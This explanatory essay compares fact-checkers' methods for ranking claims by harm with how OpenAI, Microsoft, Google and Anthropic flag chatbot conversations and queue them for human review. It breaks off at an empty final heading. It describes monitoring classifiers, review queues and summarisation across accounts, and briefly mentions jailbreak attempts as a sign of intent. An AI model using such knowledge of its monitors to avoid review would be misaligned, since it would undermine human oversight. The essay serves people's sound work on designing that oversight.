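# Ranking flagged AI outputs for human review: what fact-checkers' harm triage offers and where it does not fit

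## What do fact-checkers and AI safety reviewers each have to sort?

Fact-checkers test public statements against evidence and publish the results. *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the magazine journalism of the early twentieth century. Fact-checking has since become a profession of its own. AI safety review is much newer. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use software to scan conversations for signs of danger and employ people to read some of what it flags. Both kinds of reviewer face far more material than they can get through, so they practise triage, which means deciding which cases to review first and which not to review at all.

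### From a Facebook reel to a verdict

On 29 June 2026, a short video appeared on Facebook showing someone boiling turmeric root. An AI-generated voice told viewers with tumours in the neck or ovaries to drink the liquid twice a day before meals for a month. One of the pages that posted the video had 1.4 million followers.

Fact-checkers check individual claims rather than whole videos. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, defines a claim as "the checkable part of any sentence". Fact-checkers set aside opinions and vague statements at this stage. They also set aside most predictions, because no evidence available today could settle them. That left one claim from the reel, that turmeric shrinks tumours.

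VERA Files, a fact-checking organisation in the Philippines, asked the government's institute for traditional medicine about the claim. The institute replied that it recognises neither turmeric nor curcumin, the root's main active compound, as a treatment for any tumour or cancer. It also warned that delaying proper care can let a treatable cancer advance, and that high doses of turmeric can interfere with the liver enzymes that process some chemotherapy drugs. VERA Files then checked the page's other posts and found that they repeatedly presented kitchen ingredients as cures. On 14 August it published an article rating the claim false, *Turmeric does NOT shrink neck, ovary tumors* (2026).

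By then the reel was 46 days old and had 1.1 million views and 3,400 shares. Some of the delay may have come from waiting for comment from a primary source, which fact-checkers told Sehat and colleagues takes a lot of time and sometimes comes to nothing. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which false information could collect 95% of its impressions within 24 hours. A claim that waits a week for review may therefore already have had most of its views.

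VERA Files had to decide that the reel was worth checking before it had the evidence to call the claim false.

### From an automatic flag to an arrest

AI safety reviewers have to distinguish between outputs, conversations and accounts. An output is a single answer from the model, a conversation is the whole exchange between one user and the model, and an account covers everything a user does under one login, possibly over months. A reviewer may need all three because a message that looks harmless by itself can look worse as part of a pattern across one long conversation or several, as OpenAI noted in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

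A case reported in August 2026 involved a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida whose girlfriend had left him in March. His messages to ChatGPT about the relationship turned violent. Citing the arrest warrant, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) that he wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He said he would wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. He also told ChatGPT that she knew nothing of these threats.

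OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations. A flag is a mark, set by software or a person, to show that an output, conversation or account may need review. Flagged cases wait in a review queue, in the order the system gives them, until a person reads them. At OpenAI, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can then dismiss the case, lower its priority, ban the user or send the case up for a deeper investigation.

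OpenAI reported the analyst, and the FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives there compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent to the woman, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had told ChatGPT about. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide from what he had typed, without the text messages that helped the detectives judge the threat.

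### Why most cases go unread

The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that more than 30 projects stopped posting during 2025, while ten started. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

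A team's output is correspondingly modest. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* reports just over 643 fact checks for the year, or two to three per working day. Saju and colleagues repeat a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 a year worldwide, or some 300 a day.

Full Fact builds monitoring software for itself and other organisations that processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Its first filter removes predictions and other sentences that nobody can check, leaving tens of thousands. Full Fact (2025) says its own team can go through no more than "a tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. Sehat and colleagues asked 23 professional fact-checkers whether they managed to check and publish everything they considered important, and the answer was overwhelmingly no.

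Chatbot companies start from a larger number than fact-checkers do. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. If its software flagged one user in 100,000 each week, a rate invented here for illustration, 12,000 people would enter the review queue every week, some of them with months of conversation history. Very few cases lead to a law enforcement referral. OpenAI made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post that Bot Mutiny quotes in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

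Software, including models that can reason about text, already does the first pass of AI safety review, so human attention is the scarce resource. Privacy is a second limit, one that fact-checkers mostly do not face. Users' conversations with AI are private, and reading one is an intrusion even when it turns out to be innocent, so a company with unlimited staff would still have grounds for leaving most of them unread. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see partly for this reason.

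Precision and recall measure how well a review system works. Precision is the share of flagged or reviewed cases that are real, and recall is the share of all real cases that review finds. Suppose the software flags 200 conversations in a day, 40 of which contain a real threat, and misses another ten that do. Precision is 40 out of 200, or 20%. If people read every flagged conversation, recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

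If the reviewers have time for only 100 conversations and choose them at random, they will find about 20 of the threats, and recall drops to 40%. If the queue is ordered so that all 40 real threats are in the first 100, recall stays at 80% and the precision of what they read doubles to 40%. The staff and the detection software are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from the order of the queue.

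### A flag is not a place in the queue

That example treats every real case as equally important, but cases also differ in severity. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is.

Detection means estimating whether somebody broke a rule, while triage means deciding which case to review first. Software can express either as a score, which makes them easy to confuse. A company that sorts its queue by the estimated probability of a violation is in effect using that probability as a measure of priority.

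Sorting flagged outputs by the software's confidence that a rule was broken can put harmless cases ahead of potentially dangerous ones. Suppose one user pastes in a trick from an internet forum to make the chatbot write an obscene limerick. OpenAI's rules forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so the software may be 99% sure of a violation, even though the limerick harms nobody. Another user has spent a week asking about rifles and now asks, perhaps for a novel, what time a certain politician leaves the office. The chance that anything is wrong may be only 5%, so reviewers would see this conversation after the limerick.

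OpenAI's wording allows for a difference between breaking a rule and posing a risk. Its reviewers can dismiss or deprioritise a case as "low risk or non-violative", so a case that breaks the rules can still be deprioritised if its risk is low. OpenAI also has them ask separately whether a user violated a policy and whether that user may go on to commit violence.

Fact-checkers also have to separate how false a claim is from how much it matters. Sehat and colleagues contrast a hoax about a celebrity's death with a false claim that certain toxic seeds give immunity to COVID-19. Both are plainly false, but only the second is likely to put anyone in hospital. In *Fact checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) turns this distinction into a procedure. A checker first asks whether a claim would substantially mislead people, then whether enough of them believe it, and are able and motivated to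 act on it, for a particular harm to follow.

Severity and audience size can also conflict. In mid-2025, Facebook posts began claiming that Jameson whiskey mixed with garlic cures HIV. The main post had drawn some 46,000 views when Africa Check debunked it, in an article republished by allAfrica as *Ignore Social Media Posts Claiming Mixture of Jameson Whiskey and Garlic*. That is about a twenty-fourth of the turmeric reel's audience, yet a reader who gave up HIV medication because of the post could die. A false claim doesn't always need many believers to cause harm, either. Cunliffe-Jones points to "Pizzagate", the false story of a child abuse ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. Thousands of people believed it, but it took only one of them to carry out an armed attack.

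Fact-checkers with limited time have to choose which claims to check. Full Fact weighs reach and potential harm, among many other factors, and admits that the choice is "not an exact science". *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) compares the task to ranking search results, where many factors determine what belongs at the top and competent people can reasonably disagree about them.

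### A public claim and a private answer

Because the turmeric reel was public, VERA Files could see how many people had watched and shared it, and could publish a correction for the same public to read. Most chatbot outputs have only one reader, the user who asked for them. Sometimes that user is writing almost privately. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida woman who used Claude like a diary. According to an arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged threats she had allegedly made against a sheriff's office, and the matter reached the police after a human review. Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

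Fact-checkers developed their ways of ranking harm for public statements. Sehat and colleagues' FABLE questionnaire scores a message on social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness, and they suggest that content moderators could use it too. Reviewers at AI companies have to rank a queue of flagged outputs and have no agreed public method for doing it, so they have reason to borrow from fact-checkers. How much of a method built for public claims still works on an answer seen only by the person who requested it?

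## How do fact-checkers judge which false claims could do the most harm?

Most fact-checkers rely on experience and newsroom discussion. Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 professionals working in 15 countries and found that they typically chose claims without a settled procedure. All of them put physical harm first. They also weighed how urgent a claim was, how much work it would take to check, and what different stakeholders wanted from them.

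One Indian fact-checker interviewed for *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* counted a harmful claim as viral "in some sense" if it had reached the newsroom's WhatsApp helpline, even if a search of Facebook or Twitter turned up only a few posts. The checker thought a harmful claim that was viral nowhere might still be worth checking, because if the newsroom was discussing it, other people probably were too.

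That reasoning is sensible, but a new colleague would struggle to apply it in the same way, and an editor would struggle to explain afterwards why one claim was prioritized over another. Sehat and colleagues wrote the FABLE questionnaire to structure such decisions, and four experts reviewed it.

### The five dimensions of FABLE

FABLE is an acronym of the five dimensions. The turmeric reel, which told people with tumours to drink the boiled root for a month, shows what each one covers.

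Fragmentation is how much a message adds over time to distrust between groups or towards institutions. The reel would probably score low, unless viewers also took it as a sign that doctors were hiding a cheap cure.

Actionability is how far a message spurs people to actions that directly cause harm. The reel was certainly a call to action, since it gave viewers a drink to make, a schedule and a length of treatment. But a cup of turmeric water is safe enough for most people. The main danger is that somebody puts off seeing a doctor, and a checker has to decide whether that counts as direct harm.

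Believability is how likely a particular community is to accept a message as true. It varies by audience, so a family that already uses turmeric as a home remedy may accept a claim about turmeric that a cancer nurse would dismiss.

Likelihood of spread is how many places and people a message reaches or may reach. By the time VERA Files published its article, a checker could see the reel's view count. On the first morning, a checker would have had to guess its reach from the size of the pages that posted it.

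Exploitativeness is how far a message plays on fear, vulnerability or lack of resources. The reel offered people with tumours a remedy that costs almost nothing, so it could play on both their fear and their lack of money.

The table below turns each definition into two plain yes-or-no questions. The last two columns give the number of questions each dimension has in the full questionnaire and the share of the total it can contribute.

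| Dimension | Two questions that follow from the definition | Questions in FABLE | Share of the maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Does the message add to distrust between groups? Does it add to distrust towards institutions? | 6 | 11% |
| Actionability | Does the message spur people to do something? Would doing it directly cause harm? | 9 | 17% |
| Believability | Is there a community that would accept the message as true? Is that the community now receiving it? | 12 | 23% |
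| Likelihood of spread | Is the message publicly accessible? Is it on a popular platform? | 15 | 28% |
| Exploitativeness | Does the message play on fear? Does it play on vulnerability or lack of resources? | 11 | 21% |

The full questionnaire has 53 questions. At twenty seconds per question, one claim would take almost 18 minutes, so a team could use it on a shortlist but hardly on every claim its monitoring software found.

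### Adding up the answers

Each "yes" earns one point. The points within each of the five dimensions make a subtotal, and the subtotals add up to a total. Checkers can also subtract their "don't know" answers.

The optional step of subtracting a point for each "don't know" tends to push new claims down the list, because a claim that appeared an hour ago will usually have more unknowns than one that has circulated for a month. A claim with 20 "yes" answers and eight "don't know" answers, for example, drops from 20 points to 12. New claims are also the ones that could still be corrected before they spread widely. Leaving unknowns out of the score avoids this penalty. It would still help to record them separately, since eight unknowns may be a good reason to spend ten minutes finding out more.

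The total also implicitly weights each category by its number of questions. Likelihood of spread has 15 questions and fragmentation has six, so a message can earn two and a half times as many points for reach as for its effect on trust. That ratio arises because reach is easier to break down into yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't show which category matters more for harm.

One of the four expert reviewers warned Sehat and colleagues against adding the dimensions together. There are at least two good reasons not to, besides the uneven question counts. The first is that a sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another. A joke that millions share but nobody believes could score most of the 15 points for spread, and so outrank believable but bad medical advice in a small patients' group.

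The other is double counting. A fact-checker interviewed for *Checkworthiness* wanted software to find claims that were likely to spread, which they described as using loaded language that evokes chaos and fear. If that is right, fear raises a message's score twice, once for exploitativeness because the message plays on fear, and again for likelihood of spread because fear gets it shared.

The subtotals are still useful despite both problems. They can show an editor that a claim has high actionability and low reach, which a total of 27 would not show. But five subtotals don't rank one claim above another, so someone with time for only one of two claims still has to decide which to take.

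### The kind of harm and the amount

FABLE's dimensions all concern how much harm a message could cause, not whether that harm is physical, social, financial or of some other kind. Sehat and colleagues decline to rank the kinds of harm, even though everyone they interviewed put physical harm first.

There is a case for not ranking types of harm against each other. A strict rule that physical harm always comes first would put a fake remedy that causes a mild rash ahead of an investment scam that empties people's savings. It would also put the remedy ahead of a rumour that sets two communities against each other, although the rumour might later lead to violence. Newsrooms in different places may reasonably rank these harms differently, and a questionnaire meant for fact-checkers around the world would have trouble settling on one order.

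A drawback of the FABLE score is that it doesn't reliably reflect severity, which many fact-checkers would consider first. For example, two messages in the same patients' group might both be believable, spread equally fast and play on the fear of illness. One sells a useless herbal tea for £15, while the other persuades people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. Most of their FABLE answers could be the same, though only the second is likely to kill anyone. Counting "yes" answers gives a checker no reliable way to register that difference, because a "yes" about a directly harmful action is worth one point whether the harm is a wasted £15 or a death. A team using FABLE therefore has to assess severity separately.

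### Two claims with nearly the same score

Sehat and colleagues illustrate the framework with two cases: a claim about a vaccine and fertility, and an accusation against a candidate. The pair is useful because the two claims would cause harm in very different ways.

The obvious response to believing that a vaccine causes infertility is to refuse it. The claim plays on a strong fear, and people who hope to have children have the most reason to listen. An accusation against a candidate may reach more people in a week than the vaccine claim, especially if rival politicians and news programmes repeat it. It may also deepen distrust of the candidate's party or of the election. But its effect on what people do is less certain, because many who believe it would have voted the same way anyway.

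The "yes" counts in the next table are invented here to show the arithmetic, and are not the scores in *Misinformation as a Harm*.

| Dimension | Vaccine and fertility | Accusation against a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation (of 6) | 2 | 3 |
| Actionability (of 9) | 6 | 2 |
| Believability (of 12) | 8 | 6 |
| Likelihood of spread (of 15) | 5 | 14 |
| Exploitativeness (of 11) | 7 | 4 |
| Total (of 53) | 28 | 29 |
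| Average of the five percentages | 53% | 50% |

The accusation ranks first by one point if the team simply adds up the scores. But the vaccine claim ranks first if the team counts every dimension equally, by turning each subtotal into a percentage and averaging the five. The order depends on whether the team gives equal weight to questions or to dimensions, and it could easily make that choice without noticing.

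The profiles are more informative than either summary. The vaccine claim scores high on actionability, believability and exploitativeness, while the accusation gets almost half its points from spread. A team with a health desk and a politics desk might give one claim to each. A team of three people a week before polling day might take the accusation first, because a correction would need to appear before the vote. A count of "yes" answers across the five dimensions is a poor way to express that deadline.

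### Cunliffe-Jones's three questions

Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded Africa Check, has built a model that works by elimination. He took 250 claims circulating in Africa that fact-checkers had found to be false or misleading, and compared those that had caused or contributed to harm with outwardly similar ones that had not. He based the model on the differences. He published it first in his 2025 book, *Fake News – What's the Harm?*, and then in a shorter account, *Fact checking what matters*, in July 2026.

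He defines harm narrowly, as an objectively verifiable and substantive injury to a person, a group or society, such as illness, violence, a distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief by itself doesn't count, nor does a passing emotional reaction. He accepts that every substantively false claim adds slightly to distrust, but he treats this as a background effect, not a reason to single out a particular claim. Much of what FABLE records under fragmentation would therefore count for little in his model, unless repetition gave it the potential to cause a specific injury.

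The checker takes three questions in order.

1. Would someone who believed the claim come away with a substantively false understanding? A news report of an air crash that gets the type of plane wrong still leaves readers with the right idea of what happened. A report that a healthy person has died does not. True statements can fail this test too, if somebody has taken them out of context in a way that misleads.

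2. Do enough people think the claim is true to cause the harm in question, if they act on it? The checker first estimates how many people it would take, on a scale that runs from one person through dozens or hundreds to thousands. Then the checker looks at how far the claim has spread and how its audience has responded. Where there is no direct evidence of belief, Cunliffe-Jones suggests five signs that a claim will seem credible: it is plausible, it is easy to take in, it repeats or fits a familiar story, it stirs emotion, and it comes from a source the audience trusts.

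3. Do the believers have both the capacity and the motivation to act, either now or later if the claim keeps coming round? People who believe a false story about a foreign company can't boycott it if none of its products are on sale where they live.

A claim that fails at any step is ruled out as a source of specific harm, unless it does damage whether or not anybody believes it. The 250 included claims that hurt people traumatised by earlier events, clickbait that spread computer viruses, and false numbers that entered bureaucratic procedures. The checker has to look for these cases separately before considering whether people would believe the claim.

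Elimination avoids one of the problems with adding up points. The widely shared joke that nobody believes would get many points in a sum, but here the second question eliminates it, however widely it has spread. But one wrong answer can also eliminate a dangerous claim. If the checker underestimates how many people believe a rumour, the rumour is eliminated, whereas in FABLE the same mistake would lower its score by a few points out of 53.

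The model also guards against speculation with what Cunliffe-Jones calls a dual key. Existing research must show that similar claims have caused the same kind of harm before, and evidence about the present claim, its audience and its context must show that the conditions for that harm exist now. This stops checkers from assuming that every rumour will lead to disaster, but it also makes them slow to recognise a new kind of harm, because no earlier cases have been documented.

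### One believer or thousands

The model's most useful addition to FABLE is the number of people who must act on a false claim for it to cause a given harm. The Pizzagate attack took only one believer. Thousands of people would have to believe a false claim and act on it to change an election result or create a boycott that hurts a large company. FABLE has one dimension for spread, with the same 15 questions in both cases.

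The number of people who must believe a claim before it does harm depends more on the harm than on the claim. An accusation against a candidate might swing an election, but only if thousands of voters believed it, lived in the right place and changed their vote before polling day. It might also lead a single believer to attack the candidate. A checker therefore needs to know which harm is being considered before judging whether "enough people" believe the accusation, and the answer could be different for each harm.

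Audience size still matters when one person is enough to cause the harm, because a larger audience is more likely to include that person. Suppose each believer independently has a one in 10,000 chance of acting violently. If *n* people believe the claim, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is about 39% with 5,000 believers and over 99% with 50,000. Another tenfold increase would barely change the chance of an attack, though it could lead to more attacks. A boycott needs many people, so if 5,000 believers each had the same chance of joining one, the claim could be ignored, since the expected number of participants would be 0.5. The one in 10,000 figure is invented and real believers influence each other, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why a count of views can be a poor guide to danger.

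The vaccine claim can do harm whether one person believes it or many do. One person who refuses a vaccine because of it may fall ill, but an outbreak usually requires many people in the same place to refuse. To judge which was likely, a fact-checker would need to know where the believers lived, and the total number of views would not help much.

### From a model to a tool

In 2024 Cunliffe-Jones and researchers from Africa Check, the French news agency AFP and Full Fact turned the model into two sets of questions and tested them for six months. CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute, where Cunliffe-Jones is a visiting researcher, described the results in *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*.

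Checkers use the first tool, which has seven questions, while they are still choosing claims. Its results are provisional because nobody has yet established whether the claim is false. They use the second, which has 14 questions, after finishing the fact check, when they know much more. Only the first can help with triage. The second is for building a record of which claims had the potential for harm, of what kind, and for whom. For a health claim, for instance, the checker should record that people with a certain condition might stop taking an effective medicine, rather than just "health".

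The participants ran 100 false claims through the second tool and sorted the possible consequences into eight fields, from physical health to business and the economy. Election campaigns were under way in the countries concerned, and CAMRI warns that the mix would be different in another place and time. In a separate study of the trial, two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that the seven questions made checkers think harder before pursuing a claim, revealed harmful scenarios that were not obvious at first, and helped them quickly set aside claims with little potential for harm.

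Further trials have followed in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute is using the model in a study of AI-generated misinformation. Full Fact has also automated a version of the model. Nyariki (2025) reports in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that the software weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. Editors can switch on this ranking to see the likely harmful claims first, but they still decide what to investigate. Automation addresses the complaint that no team has time for a questionnaire on every claim. However, the software has to estimate, from little more than a claim's wording and where it appeared, things that Cunliffe-Jones wants checkers to establish from audience responses and evidence of what people have done.

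### What else decides which claims get checked

Fact-checkers must also consider whether a claim can be verified, because they can't publish a verdict on a claim that no evidence could settle, however dangerous it is. In the *Checkworthiness* interviews, one South African checker called verifiability "non-negotiable," and six of the 16 participants said they looked for verifiable claims first and thought about everything else afterwards.

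Three participants from India disagreed. They put likely harm first, and one explained that if a claim was really harmful, the team would respond even when it couldn't be fact-checked directly, by presenting other relevant opinions alongside it. They saw preventing unrest as part of their job, along with checking facts. The study, with only 16 participants, is too small to show how Indian fact-checkers in general differ from others, but it does show that professionals disagree about something as basic as which criterion to apply first.

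Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, who ran the study, wanted to see what checkers did as well as what they said. They built a search tool containing COVID-19 tweets and trained software to estimate whether each tweet was verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of interest to the public. Participants set the importance of each factor with a slider from 0 to 1, and the list reordered as they moved the sliders. To score each tweet for ranking, the tool multiplied each estimated probability by the checker's chosen weight, squared the results and added them up. Squaring made the ranking respond strongly to the checker's priorities. For example, an 80% probability of being harmful added 0.16 to a tweet's score when the harm slider was at 0.5, and 0.64 when it was at 1.

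Before the session, participants had rated the importance of each factor out of five. Verifiability had the lowest average rating but got the highest average weight, and harm fell from first place in the ratings to third in the weights.

| Factor | Stated importance (out of 5) | Average slider weight during the task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmful | 4.81 | 0.62 |
| Likely false | 4.63 | 0.73 |
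| Interest to the public | 4.50 | 0.39 |
| Verifiable | 4.44 | 0.77 |

The differences in stated importance were too small to be statistically significant, and among the slider weights only public interest differed clearly from the rest. Participants said that harmful claims were easy to spot and false ones were the hardest, so they may have given harm a modest weight because they needed less help with it. Still, public interest dropped a lot between stated importance and slider weight. Checkers who call a factor important may give it little weight when ranking real claims, so a harm ranking built only from interviews could give that factor too much weight.

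Liu and colleagues inferred from the logs that checkers seemed to work through the factors in stages rather than blend them all at once. The checkers kept the slider for a first factor high, as an entry requirement. They moved the sliders for a second group up and down as they searched, and used the remaining factors only when the others had produced too little. Eight of the 16 checkers showed all three stages clearly, six showed part of the pattern, and two showed none. This is closer to Cunliffe-Jones's sequence of questions than to FABLE's total, although the checkers mostly began with verifiability, while he begins with how a false claim would affect somebody's understanding.

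Participants usually weighed harm and public interest together, partly because a fact check can publicise an obscure claim. Curiosity also played a part. Some checkers look into surprising claims that turn out to be true, because readers would like to know why they are true.

Sehat and colleagues report that payment per article and web traffic also affect which claims fact-checkers choose. A fact-checker paid per article has a reason to write three quick debunks instead of doing one difficult investigation, and a site that depends on visitors has a reason to cover what people are already searching for. These incentives do not have to conflict with prioritising harm, since a popular claim may also be dangerous, but both discourage a slow investigation into a false cancer treatment in a language with few readers. A few participants in the *Checkworthiness* study said that partnerships with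 social media platforms led them to give extra attention to claims that were likely to be false. These partnerships may not last. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, Nyariki reports, and Google later withdrew support for Full Fact that had been worth more than £1 million the year before.

Fact-checkers are also journalists, or work much like them, and they consider what makes a good story. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) examines how they select claims using news value theory, which studies the features that lead editors to pick one event over another. Familiar examples are prominent speakers and current controversies, and both can draw attention away from a harmful claim from a little-known source.

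Because fact-checkers weigh so many considerations, different teams choose different claims. Wikipedia's *Fact checking* summarises research by Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who compared 1,178 fact checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the *Washington Post*. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, less than a quarter of the *Post*'s total. The small overlap may partly reflect a sensible division of labour, since two newsrooms gain little by checking the same statement. Past choices are therefore a poor guide to which claims fact-checkers consider most harmful, because a team may have skipped a claim that seemed harmless, uncheckable or dull, or that another team had already checked.

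### How little testing either model has had

The evidence for FABLE consists of the interviews, the comments of four expert reviewers and the two worked cases. The interviews are good evidence that fact-checkers care about harm and would like help judging it, but they can't show that the questionnaire measures harm. To test that, researchers would have to ask several checkers to score the same claims independently, see whether the scores agreed, and then check whether the high-scoring claims did more damage than the low-scoring ones.

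Cunliffe-Jones's model has been used more, but it has not been validated much more. He built it from 250 claims whose outcomes were known, which is an advantage over starting from opinion, but a model will usually fit the cases it was built from. University of Westminster (2024) announced that the three organisations in the trial would review "hundreds" of claims, but the published results cover 100. Researchers from the same organisations had helped to develop the tools, and most of the reported benefits are about how useful people found them.

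The Wisconsin-Madison researchers raised the problem of consistency, writing that applying such a complex model accurately across different people and organisations "poses a challenge", and recommended more training. In *Fact checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones lists consistency among the things still to be examined, and says he wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. CAMRI mentions that authorities in France and the United Kingdom were investigating the consequences of two of the 100 claims in the trial, which is encouraging but far too few to show how often the model's predictions are right.

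Diet-MisRAT, a tool for rating misleading content about nutrition, gives each item a weighted risk score and a green, amber or red label. Its results went through five rounds of testing and calibration, including a comparison with the judgements of nearly 60 specialists, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A new tool can spot diet and nutrition misinformation* (2026). Neither general model has a comparable published test. But a score that matches the specialists' judgements may only repeat their mistakes, because the comparison doesn't measure how many people the diet advice made ill.

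Harm scores are hard to check against outcomes. If fact-checkers promptly correct a high-scoring claim and nobody comes to harm, the score may have been wrong, or the correction may have worked. Nobody looks into low-scoring claims, so any harm they do may never be discovered. The Wisconsin-Madison researchers therefore recommended recording every claim that goes through the model, including those it rates as harmless. Without those records, a team could calculate its precision from the claims it chose to pursue, but it could not estimate its recall.

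## How do AI companies decide which flagged conversations a person reads?

AI companies publish a fair amount about how their software detects misuse, but little about which flagged cases people read first. OpenAI has given the fullest account of review for a consumer chatbot. Microsoft has come closest to publishing a way of scoring cases by harm. Neither company has said that its reviewers read cases in order of rank.

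### From a flag to an investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI names four main kinds of software that raise flags. Classifiers are models that sort text or images into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat". Reasoning models work through a question in steps before answering. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. Blocklists contain forbidden items, such as words or web addresses.

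These flags vary a lot in how informative they are. A hash match is strong evidence, because somebody has already identified the matching file as illegal. A blocklist match may mean only that the user typed a certain word. OpenAI would have good reason to handle the two differently, but it hasn't said whether they go into the same queue.

Trained staff then read the case in context and dismiss it, deprioritise it, ban the user or escalate it. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones. The option to deprioritise implies that cases have some order of priority, but OpenAI doesn't explain what sets the order or whether anyone returns to a deprioritised case.

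OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Staff assess the overall level of risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", which it hasn't published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The structured assessment therefore comes after a reviewer has read the case, too late to help decide which case to open first. OpenAI's criteria resemble the longer of Cunliffe-Jones's two tools, which checkers also use after finishing a fact check. OpenAI may well have an equivalent of the shorter tool for choosing cases, but it hasn't described one.

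### What Microsoft, Google and Anthropic publish

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and monitors how those businesses use the models. Classifiers first label harmful prompts and answers by category and severity. Other software then looks for patterns across a customer's use and produces a score. According to Microsoft, the score reflects how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether it looks intentional, and the trend and urgency of the pattern. Repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) count as a sign of intent. The score therefore includes severity, which FABLE doesn't reliably capture.

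However, a person doesn't necessarily review material with a high score. By default, another AI model checks the flagged material, and a person may review it if the model's confidence is too low in a complex case or if automated review is unavailable. The automated check may cover only a sample of a customer's prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's privacy documentation.

Sending people the uncertain cases is a sensible use of their judgement, but it doesn't ensure that they see the most harmful ones. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability that one customer is writing malware and a 55% probability that another is harassing somebody. A person might read the harassment case and never see the malware case. A company that sent people its most severe cases instead would choose the malware case.

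Google describes a third criterion, persistence. Developers build products on its Gemini models through projects, and a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" may go to manual review, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Staff then confirm or correct the software's classification. They may also assess any prompt or output that the safety filters flag, so persistence is probably not the only reason a person reads a conversation. For Google's own AI products, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes both automated systems and human review, with restrictions on the user's account for repeated violations.

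The model a customer uses also affects how much Google could review. For most models on its cloud service, Google Cloud may log prompts once classifiers detect suspicious activity, and keep them for up to 90 days. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days, so an investigator can look back at conversations that seemed harmless at the time.

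Contracts can rule out human review. Microsoft lets approved business customers opt out, for instance because they handle highly confidential material. Google Cloud has no right to conduct human review under some enterprise contracts for its "Frontier Models". Two identical conversations could therefore have different chances of being read by a person, depending on the customers' contracts.

Anthropic does much of its checking during conversations. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that each detect a particular kind of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system can stop the answer entirely. This can prevent some harm without anyone reading the conversation.

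Anthropic also looks for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Its technique, hierarchical summarisation, condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. One request for a political comment in the voice of a retired teacher would not stand out, but 3,000 requests from one account, each in the voice of a different invented person, could be an influence operation. Anthropic uses the technique to monitor possible cyber misuse and Claude's ability to operate a computer.

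Anthropic's Unified Harm Framework sorts harms into physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy harms. These categories mostly describe the kind of harm, which FABLE does not consider. Anthropic's staff also consider the likelihood and scale of misuse when they write policies and enforcement procedures, but the company says the framework is not "a formal grading system". It has not published a way to rank individual cases using the framework.

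| Company and service | What the software examines | When a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Conversations and accounts, including behaviour over time | After a flag on a conversation or account |
| Microsoft, Azure | Prompts and answers, then a business customer's pattern of use | When automated review is unsure or unavailable |
| Google, Gemini for developers | Prompts and outputs, then a developer's project | Possibly after a flag, or after consistently suspicious activity |
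| Anthropic, Claude | Exchanges as they happen, then summaries across an account | Not specified |

A case at Microsoft or Google may cover far more people than a case at OpenAI. For example, a business customer could be a shop whose chatbot serves 50,000 people, one of whom keeps asking it for bomb recipes. Microsoft's own monitoring scores the shop. Microsoft also offers the shop a separate tool that lists individual users with an abuse score from 0 to 1. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes this score as a weighted combination of results across categories of harm. The shop then has to decide what to do about the user. Microsoft advises customers to check other evidence first, because a high score doesn't prove abuse.

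### Separate routes for some kinds of harm

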